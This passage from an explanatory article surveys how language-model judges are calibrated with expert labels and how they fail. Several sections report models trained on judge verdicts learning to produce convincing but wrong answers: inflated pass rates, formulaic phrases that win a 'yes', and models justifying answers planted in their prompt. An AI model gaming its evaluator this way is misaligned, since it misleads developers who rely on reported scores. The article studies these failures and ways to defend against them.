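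They also used the method to improve the instructions of an airline customer-service agent. They ran 25 training tasks eight times each, recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and built a combined score from those 200 results. An optimiser then rewrote the agent's instructions to raise this score. On 25 other tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the optimiser used the true outcomes directly.

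That gain is encouraging and, unlike the gain from Wahi's stock phrases, it is a gain in real success. But the difference between 72% and 68% is one task out of 25. The score was also trained on 200 true outcomes, which are more numerous and more reliable than 80 human ratings would be. Ryan and colleagues warn that scores built from so few different tasks may pick up quirks of those tasks, and they recommend having experts review the chosen measures.

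### Asking experts for their reasons

Developers can also get more from each label. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* on hamel.dev, Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, recommends relying on the one expert whose judgment matters most for the product. The expert marks each output as pass or fail and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until he sees no new kinds of failure. He then puts some of the critiques into the judge's instructions as worked examples.

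At Honeycomb, a software company, Husain built a judge for a feature that turns plain-language requests into database queries. One user asked for the slowest trace (a trace is the record of a single request passing through a system). The generated query found the longest duration but didn't group the results by trace, so it couldn't show which trace was slowest. Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, explained this in a critique, which Husain included in the judge's instructions. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with Carter more than 90% of the time.

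A small sample would make that figure imprecise. With 30 queries, for example, 27 matches would give 90%, with an interval from about 74% to 97%. Carter may also have sometimes deferred to the model, because the spreadsheet Husain sent him included its critique and verdict for each query. Carter said that reading the critiques made him realise he had judged some unusual cases inconsistently. This may have improved his labels, but some of the agreement may have come from Carter changing his judgments to match the model's. An expert can avoid this problem by grading before seeing the judge's verdict.

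Husain wants a single expert because several would apply different standards. But the judge also learns that expert's mistakes, and comparing its judgments with the same expert's won't reveal them. Husain also advises measuring errors only on outputs that aren't included in the judge's instructions.

Written reasons could have prevented one of Wahi's failures. Some of his reviewers' written comments contradicted the inverted labels, so a program or person comparing the two could have found the fault before the optimiser deleted the tax rules.

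### Standards that change during grading

Carter's experience is common. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, which turns a person's grades into automatic checks. GPT-4 proposes criteria and writes several checks for each, and EvalGen keeps those that best match the grades. The practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and things from tweets.

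Five of the nine practitioners changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. People need criteria before they can grade, but they also discover their criteria by grading. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake. Two first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. One practitioner twice failed an answer to stay consistent with earlier grades, though they didn't believe it was bad.

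A few early labels, given before the expert's standard changed, matter little among thousands but may be half the data in a set of 15 or 30. The simplest remedy is for the expert to regrade the first outputs at the end and treat the early grades as practice. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a tool that derives criteria by comparing outputs that received the same score with outputs that received different scores.

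Changing standards can also make a system appear to improve. The practitioners who relaxed the proper-noun rule did so after seeing what the model usually produced, and the same answers would have passed more often under the new rule. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses control ideas to measure how people's standards change between two waves of ratings. If ratings rise from 3.0 to 3.4 for the controls and from 3.0 to 3.5 for the system's ideas, only 0.1 of the increase is due to the system improving.

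Shankar and colleagues also tested how well EvalGen's checks worked with only 16 grades per task. For summaries of doctors' calls with patients, the checks caught 33% of bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of good ones. For product descriptions, they caught 73% of bad outputs but wrongly failed 39% of good ones. Their discrimination, as measured for other evaluators, was low, at 0.23 for the summaries and 0.34 for the product descriptions.

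Even so, the checks matched an earlier, fully automatic tool on the medical task and beat it on the other, although that tool had all 84 or 100 grades. Choosing the right criteria seems to have mattered more than having many labels. But the researchers chose the criteria themselves, and two of them had graded every output, so the checks drew on more human knowledge than the 16 grades.

### The balance of examples in a judge's prompt

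When a developer uses expert-graded outputs as examples in a judge's instructions, the mix of passes and failures can change how strict the judge is. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* with a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, that compared answers about videos with reference answers. They gave it four worked examples and varied how many showed an accepted answer, while keeping the 200 answers it graded the same. Two people had also graded those 200 answers, with another model settling their disagreements, and had accepted 56.5%.

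| Examples in the prompt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 73% | 38% | 58.0% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (set A) | 63% | 46% | 55.5% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (set B) | 68% | 38% | 55.0% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 94% | 76% | 86.0% |

With mostly accepted examples, the system appeared right 86% of the time, which was almost 30 points too high. On a second dataset, the same examples inflated the score by 19.5 points. Mostly rejected examples didn't lower the score on either dataset. Ahmad and colleagues suggest the judge already leaned towards accepting, so accepted examples strengthened that tendency while rejected ones only offset it.

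The researchers say the bias can inflate a score but not reduce it, within the range they tested. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two sets of examples, one mostly accepted and one mostly rejected. The mostly accepted set also had a different mix of question types, although the researchers give good reasons to think this didn't cause the jump.

Developers can easily create this imbalance by accident, because good outputs are the obvious ones to use as examples. Balancing the examples kept the overall score close to the human one, but with set A, 41% of the judge's verdicts were still wrong. It accepted 40 wrong answers and rejected 42 right ones, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the total. An optimiser that used those verdicts to choose between individual answers would have acted on all 82 mistakes.

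## A model trained on its own verdicts

A developer can have one model write answers, judge them and train on its own verdicts, without anyone labeling data while the loop runs. The risk is that the model may rate its own mistakes as good answers, and training could then reinforce them.

### The case for self-evaluation

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways for models to improve without continuous human supervision. The paper says these methods are needed because expert labels are scarce and expensive, and because once a model matches its human supervisors in some field, their feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve it further.

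In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built an early version. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 example evaluations, selected because their scores agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored each one out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a training method that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The improved model wrote and scored the next batch of answers.

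After the initial training, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo on 9.9% of test requests. One round of training on its own scores raised this to 15.4%, and a second round to 20.4%. The model also became a better judge, with its scores agreeing more closely with human rankings. But GPT-4 picked the winners in the comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and the model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. The scoring instructions gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none specifically for correctness. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve performance in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

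The usual argument for self-evaluation is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, multiplying two numbers to check a factorisation takes far less work than finding the factors. For many other problems, though, a proper check means solving the problem again, and a judge that skips this can only assess whether the answer looks right. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to answer better didn't make it correspondingly better at checking its answers, although training it to check did improve its answers.

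In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), a small model, Phi-4-mini, also became more accurate on two sets of mathematics problems as it trained on its own evaluations. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned almost as much from judging itself as from larger outside judges, including on HealthBench.

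### When wrong labels cancel out

A model can also label its answers without judging them. In *majority voting*, it answers the same question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this raised the accuracy of a mathematics model's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2%. This is surprising because training rewards a wrong answer whenever it is the most common one.

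Their explanation is that each training step combines many questions (256 in their main runs), so the errors in the labels mostly cancel out. Right labels push the model's parameters partly in a common direction, while the errors in wrong labels push them in unrelated directions. A hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times one push if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated. In five models, Wilson and colleagues found that majority votes and true answers moved the parameters in the same average direction, within the margin of error.

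They also tested the explanation by corrupting true labels. Reversing up to 30% of the labels at random left the direction intact, but it was destroyed when they reversed the same share by a fixed rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. So self-generated labels can contain many errors and still be useful, as long as the errors don't follow a pattern across questions.

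Even in this favourable case, training on true answers gave a better model in the end, and *Co-RL* (2026) reports that prolonged training on majority votes makes a model degenerate and collapse. A judge that favours convincing answers also makes the same kind of mistake on every question, so its errors are unlikely to cancel out.

### Pass rate up, accuracy flat

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on such a judge's verdicts. The main model, Qwen3-4B, answered questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with whole-number answers. Zhou switched off the model's usual step-by-step reasoning and had it return only brief working and a final answer. This kept its accuracy near 20%, which left plenty of wrong answers to study.

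In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 questions four times each and judged every answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou paired answers the model accepted with answers it rejected for the same question, and used DPO to make the accepted ones more likely. Zhou audited the model on 1,319 questions it hadn't trained on, using an answer key that never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward.

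Over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to an average of 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. A developer without the answer key would have thought the system was right 94% of the time.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate, $f + c\,(t-f)$, where $f$ is the false-positive rate. If $m$ is the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects, then $t = 1-m$. Subtracting the accuracy $c$ gives

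$$\text{gap} = f + c\,(1-m-f) - c = (1-c)\,f - c\,m.$$

Zhou gives the error rates for one of the three runs, the one with the smallest effect:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 65.1% | 90.6% |

Before training, the formula gives a gap between pass rate and accuracy of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. Adding the accuracy of 0.209 gives a pass rate of 0.716, which matches what Zhou measured. After training, the gap is 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.716, and adding the accuracy of 0.202 gives a pass rate of about 0.92. The average gap over all three runs was slightly larger, at 0.735.

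Most of the gap therefore existed before training. The judge already passed two-thirds of wrong answers, and training on its verdicts added about 21 points in this run. Accuracy and the false-negative rate barely changed, so nearly all of the increase came from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

The same figures suggest why. Before training, about 72% of the answers that the judge accepted were wrong (0.515 out of 0.716), as were about 97% of those it rejected. If the proportions were similar on the training questions, most pairs trained the model to prefer whichever of two wrong answers looked better to the judge.

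The judge was the same model, so training might have made it more lenient without changing the answers. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained judge score answers from before and after training on 128 of the questions. Its false-positive rate was 0.65 on the earlier answers and 0.89 on the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, with tidy working and wrong arithmetic.

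A control run kept the data and the training method but rewarded answers that matched the key. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the gap stayed within one point of its starting value. This suggests that the judge's verdicts, not DPO itself, caused the inflation. The small gain also shows that the model could learn little under these conditions, even from perfect labels. So although the main experiment is strong evidence that the pass rate can rise while accuracy stays flat, it is only weak evidence that self-judging prevents a model from improving.

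### Correcting the score with old error rates

If a developer had carefully calibrated this judge against expert labels before training, they would have measured a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a true-positive rate of 0.964. With those rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction would have converted the untrained model's pass rate of 0.716 into its true accuracy of 21%.

After training, the pass rate in this run is about 0.92. Correcting it with the old rates gives

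$$\frac{0.918 - 0.651}{0.964 - 0.651} = 0.85.$$

The corrected score is 85%, but the true accuracy is 20%. The developer would have some reason to trust the corrected score, since the method had passed its earlier test and had lowered the raw score by several points.

The correction treats the whole rise in the pass rate as a rise in accuracy when it uses the old error rates. Plain prediction-powered inference with the old labels would subtract the old average error of 51 points and give 41%, which is closer to the true accuracy but still twice as high.

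New labels fix the bias, since the correction gives 20% again when it uses the error rates from after training. But they can't restore the judge's discrimination, which has fallen to 0.059, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimate by 17 points. The developer would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge and labelling 100 of the new answers, which would give 20%, plus or minus about 8 points. *TEMPO* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, periodically recalibrates its evaluator on labelled data during training to deal with this problem.

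### Preference for familiar answers

Using a different model as the judge is an obvious next step, because there is good evidence that models favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which.

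A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. The study therefore compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of the same answer. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than the other judges did. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol).

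Counting how often each model preferred its own answers would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competitors, but the other judges also ranked those answers first overall, and its bias was only 0.97 positions. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in just 18.8% of comparisons but still ranked that answer higher than the other judges did.

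The bias persists when the judges can't see which model wrote each answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, it fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions, so the judges seem to respond to something in the text. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows how far each judge's ranking departs from those of the other models, but not yet whose ranking is closer to an expert's.

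The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models, using a larger model from each family to judge answers from smaller ones. Judges supported their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more than the other judges did. Same-family text was also more predictable to the judge, which gave each token about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, but it fits the finding that hiding names makes little difference.

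In a self-training loop, such a preference would favour answers that already resemble the model's usual output. It can explain only part of what happened in Zhou's experiment, however, because judges from other companies accepted the same wrong answers. Zhou had these judges score Qwen3-4B's answers from before and after it trained on its own verdicts:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
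|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The model had trained only on its own verdicts, so it can't have learned quirks specific to Llama or Gemma. Llama ended up nearly as bad at telling right answers from wrong ones as the other single judges. Its false-positive rate rose by only nine points, which makes it look like the most robust of them, but it also accepted fewer right answers, down from 75% to about 65%.

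### Why a unanimous panel failed

The strict panel in the last row of the table passes an answer only if three judges from different families all accept it. It still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training. A strict panel works well when judges make unrelated mistakes, because three judges that each accept half of all wrong answers would then all accept only one in eight.

A shared weakness changes this, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge still accepts half of all wrong answers, but all three accept about 36% of them, because every judge is likely to accept the plausible ones. If training makes 90% of the wrong answers plausible, all three accept about 66%.

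Zhou's figures show both effects. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have passed 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards (the product of the three individual rates). It actually passed 44% and 55%. After training, the panel passed 581 wrong answers, and it would still have passed about 497 with independent errors, because each judge alone was by then accepting most wrong answers. The individual rates rose together because answers that became more convincing to one judge also became more convincing to the others.

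When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdicts as the reward for training the model, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou proves that no voting rule can prevent this if every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer and an extra vote in favour never turns a pass into a fail. Under these conditions, any rule passes nearly every wrong answer that looks right to all the judges.

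Judges also share mistakes when nobody has trained a model against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

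$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. However many similar judges a developer added, the figure would never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge was right on 84.2% and the panel on 77.7%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the 100 people disagreed.

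More capable judges may share even more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three models together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

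Adding weaker models to the panel supplied more independent information but didn't always improve accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On a second dataset, where the strong models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better than they did, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared errors and choose a voting rule, because neither can be done from the judges' level of agreement alone.

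### Making the judge answer first

The judge in Zhou's experiment, Qwen3-4B, was right 93% of the time when it worked on the problems without seeing anyone else's answer. It accepted wrong answers because reading a proposed solution influenced its verdict, an effect Zhou calls *anchoring*.

Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the proposed answer when uncertain. On the 128-question subset, this lowered the false-positive rate on the trained model's answers only from about 0.89 to 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the proposed answer as accepted only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, although the judge could see the proposed answer throughout.

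The subset contained only about 90 wrong answers, so a rate of 0.012 means that roughly one was accepted. A larger test over all 1,319 questions supports the result. Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the proposed answer at all. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after the model's training.

Under the matching rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge independently reaches the same answer, so the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The actual rate was lower because two wrong calculations seldom give the same number. On yes-or-no questions, any two wrong answers are identical, so the rate could reach the limit.

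The order of steps may not explain the whole improvement. Zhou limited the ordinary judge to 256 tokens, while in a later run with another model the blind solver had 2,048 tokens and could reason step by step. If the judge that answered first had a similar limit, some of the gain may have come from extra reasoning, though Zhou attributes all of it to committing first. The practical advice for developers is much the same either way, but a test with equal token limits would show whether the order itself matters.

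Zhou also used the blind solver's verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the pass rate didn't inflate, but the model's accuracy in mathematics again stayed flat.

This approach needs a judge that can do the task and an answer that software can compare. In a test on programming problems, a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge chose among them. When the same small model was the judge, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 points with one program to 59 points with 16, even without any training. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Making a larger judge sketch its own solution first reduced its gap from 38 points to 23. Doing the same with the small judge raised its gap from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong.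 A simple match won't work for essays or medical advice, where two good answers can differ in almost every word.

### Where the gap was small

The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because the pass rate can't exceed 100%. Zhou got the large gaps by suppressing reasoning, which few developers would do. When the models could reason step by step, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model was right 89% of the time, the pass rate was slightly below the true accuracy.

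The errors return on difficult tasks even without any artificial restriction. On recent programming problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reasoned freely but was right only 30% of the time, and its own verdicts overstated its accuracy by 27 points before any training. A model working at the edge of its ability is in a similar position, and that is where developers most want further improvement.

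Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise. All these results come from a single preprint, and the training experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics.

A judge can also be poor when the gap is small. In one run with step-by-step reasoning, the model was initially right 84% of the time, and the gap after training was 8.6 points, which many developers would tolerate. But the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so it would have failed a user relying on it to catch a particular mistake more than half the time. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept.

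## How many true answers keep training on course

Zhou's self-trained judge was accepting most wrong answers after only two rounds of training. Training runs usually last much longer, and every further step can push the model towards answers that its evaluator overrates. The number of true answers a developer needs therefore depends partly on how much they optimise the model.

### How true reward rises and then falls

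*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how error grows with optimisation. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the judgements of a reward model with six billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

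The researchers trained some of the language models with reinforcement learning. For others they used *best-of-n* selection, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one, leaving the language model unchanged. When one model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the small reward model picked "A sponge" from ten answers. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the large reward model rated far lower. Results for single questions are erratic, but averaged over many questions, the true reward first rose and then fell.

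To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the outputs from those of the starting model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the new outputs, the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become:

$$d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}, \qquad \text{KL} = \text{average of } \log\frac{\text{probability now}}{\text{probability at the start}}.$$

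For best-of-n, KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The true reward $R$, counted from zero at the start, then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

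With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, best-of-n gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the best of 60,000 answers is then hardly better than picking the best of four. The formula has good support, because the researchers chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it then predicted results up to 60,000. But distances are comparable only within one method, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than selection did for the same gain.

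With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones. Guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

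They also estimated, without running the experiment, what a developer would gain by training a new reward model on fresh labels in each of $k$ rounds. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances add up, each round covers $d/k$, and the total true reward is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

Over a fixed distance $d$, $k$ rounds of fresh labels therefore add $\beta d\log k$, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The real benefit could be smaller, because over-optimisation may get worse in later rounds. The experiment also left out label errors, since it treated the large reward model as correct by definition.

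### What later work changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgments used as the ground truth. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

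Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for the number of labels. With $M$ comparisons and an upper limit $K$ on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

The square root and logarithm come from a simpler problem: the best of $m$ random draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. Comparisons can only help to find the best among the answers they cover. Some labels are wasted if the limit $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, while a much larger $K$ leaves the model room to exploit errors that the labels can't correct. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising $K$ by $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

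In experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward each proxy could deliver closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix over-optimisation by buying more labels, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

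However, Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding questions, with 300 comparisons per question. The sets ranged from two questions to 1,000, so some of the gain may have come from the greater variety of questions. They also reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a model, and used no human preferences.

### Rewarding a "yes"

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) takes its reward from an evaluator's judgment, without a trained reward model. The model being trained writes six solutions to a problem. For each solution, the evaluator reads the problem, the solution and a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "yes". Training makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the average of the six, and less likely if it is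 below.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on GSM8K, the school maths problems that Zhou used, and served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in a short run. Over six trials, its accuracy stayed close to that of a model rewarded for matching the true answers.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. Solutions became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

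In one problem, Danny orders $15 of food and needs to know how much more to buy to reach the $18 minimum for free delivery. The correct answer is 3, but the model gave the answer 12 before doing any working. It then added up the prices, got $18 instead of $15, and wrote that 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

The collapse still happened when the researchers averaged rewards from a panel made up of the model itself and three frozen models from other companies. The model found wrong solutions that most of the panel scored as correct. Zhou's unanimous panel failed in much the same way.

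### Why a few true answers can be enough

Rentschler and Roberts next showed the evaluator the correct answer on a small share of problems before asking whether the solution was right. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run when the evaluator saw true answers on 10% of problems, and declined slightly when it saw them on 1%. They suggest that the true answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness.

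A simpler explanation may be that the model can't tell which problems come with a true answer, so any trick it uses will sometimes fail badly. Let $G$ be what a trick gains over an honest solution on an ordinary problem, and $L$ what it loses when the evaluator can see the true answer. If the evaluator sees the answer on a share $q$ of problems, the trick stops paying when

$$q = \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

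Suppose the evaluator gives "yes" a probability of 90% for an honest, correct solution and 99% for a trick. Suppose these probabilities change to 99% and 0.1% when the evaluator is given the true answer. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, $G$ is 0.095 and $L$ is 6.9, so the trick has a lower average reward than the honest solution once more than about 1.4% of problems have true answers. If the reward is the probability itself, the threshold is about 8%.

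These probabilities are invented, but they show how 10% could stop the collapse completely while 1% almost stopped it. They also suggest that neither figure is a general rule. A developer needs more true answers if tricks gain more reward or if the penalty for exposed tricks is smaller.

The true answers must also stay hidden from the model during training. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the model's prompt. The model learned to justify whatever answer it found there, including random ones supplied later as a test. This problem largely went away when they rewarded the model for reasoning that led logically from the question to an answer.

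### Would this work with expert labels?

A true answer in GSM8K is a whole number that can be used to check every solution to the same problem, while an expert label usually covers a single output. Rentschler and Roberts trained on 96 problems per update with six solutions each, so checking 10% of the problems takes about ten true answers per update. An expert judging every solution to those problems would make about 58 judgments per update, or 5,800 over a hundred updates. Checking 1% of the problems would still take nearly 600 judgments over the same hundred updates.

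Experts could reduce this by writing a reference answer or a list of criteria for each problem, as physicians did for HealthBench. But the evaluator would then have to judge whether a long answer met the criteria, which leaves more room for tricks than comparing two numbers. If a reference answer were wrong, training would penalize an honest solution as heavily as it penalizes a trick when the reference answer is correct. Both problems raise the share of true answers needed, perhaps well above 10%.

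The researchers' one experiment outside mathematics doesn't settle the question. They trained a model on reading-comprehension questions, rewarding it for matching the known answer and for relying only on the supplied text. It scored 70.4% on a separate test of whether models stick to a text that contradicts common knowledge, compared with 61.8% for a model trained on the known answers alone. But every training question had a known answer, and the model averaged about five points lower than the other model on ordinary comprehension questions.

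### A judge that stayed accurate for 100 steps

In Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, all the true answers come before training. Their judge is a language model with 26 billion parameters that their company, FuturixAI, adapted to choose between fixed options. It reads a problem and a solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. It does this with the options in both orders, and the average becomes $p$. A two-parameter formula then adjusts the result:

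$$\text{reward} = \sigma\big(1.04\,\text{logit}(p) - 0.56\big).$$

Here $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\sigma$ converts the result back into a probability. A stated 80% becomes about 71%. The researchers fitted the two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then left the judge unchanged. They mention "about a hundred labels" in their abstract, but used ten times as many for the training runs.

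They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 256 solutions per step. Its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when rewarded for matching the true answers. With random rewards, it reached only 72.8%. This control is useful because Qwen models can sometimes improve at mathematics even with random rewards, and the meta-evaluation experiments had no such control.

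Throughout training, the average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the model's true accuracy. The judge was therefore slightly too strict, and the model didn't learn to inflate its score. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Rentschler and Roberts | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | 4 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
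| Judge | The same model, changing as it learns | A separate, frozen model with 26 billion parameters |
| Task | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
| Length of training | Far beyond the peak in accuracy | 100 steps, with accuracy still rising |
| True answers | None, 1% or 10% of problems during training | 1,024 labelled answers before training |

Calibration probably didn't prevent the reward hacking. The formula raises or lowers scores without changing their order, so a wrong solution that the judge scored above a correct one would still rank above it. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a model with a second judge, built on the same underlying language model but read in the usual way. They calibrated it by the same procedure. It was less accurate (9 to 13 points too strict), but its score didn't inflate during training either.

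The judge's size is a more likely explanation. The judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the model it was judging, and the researchers acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from using a strong judge to train a weak model. A developer whose own model is already among the strongest can't do this.

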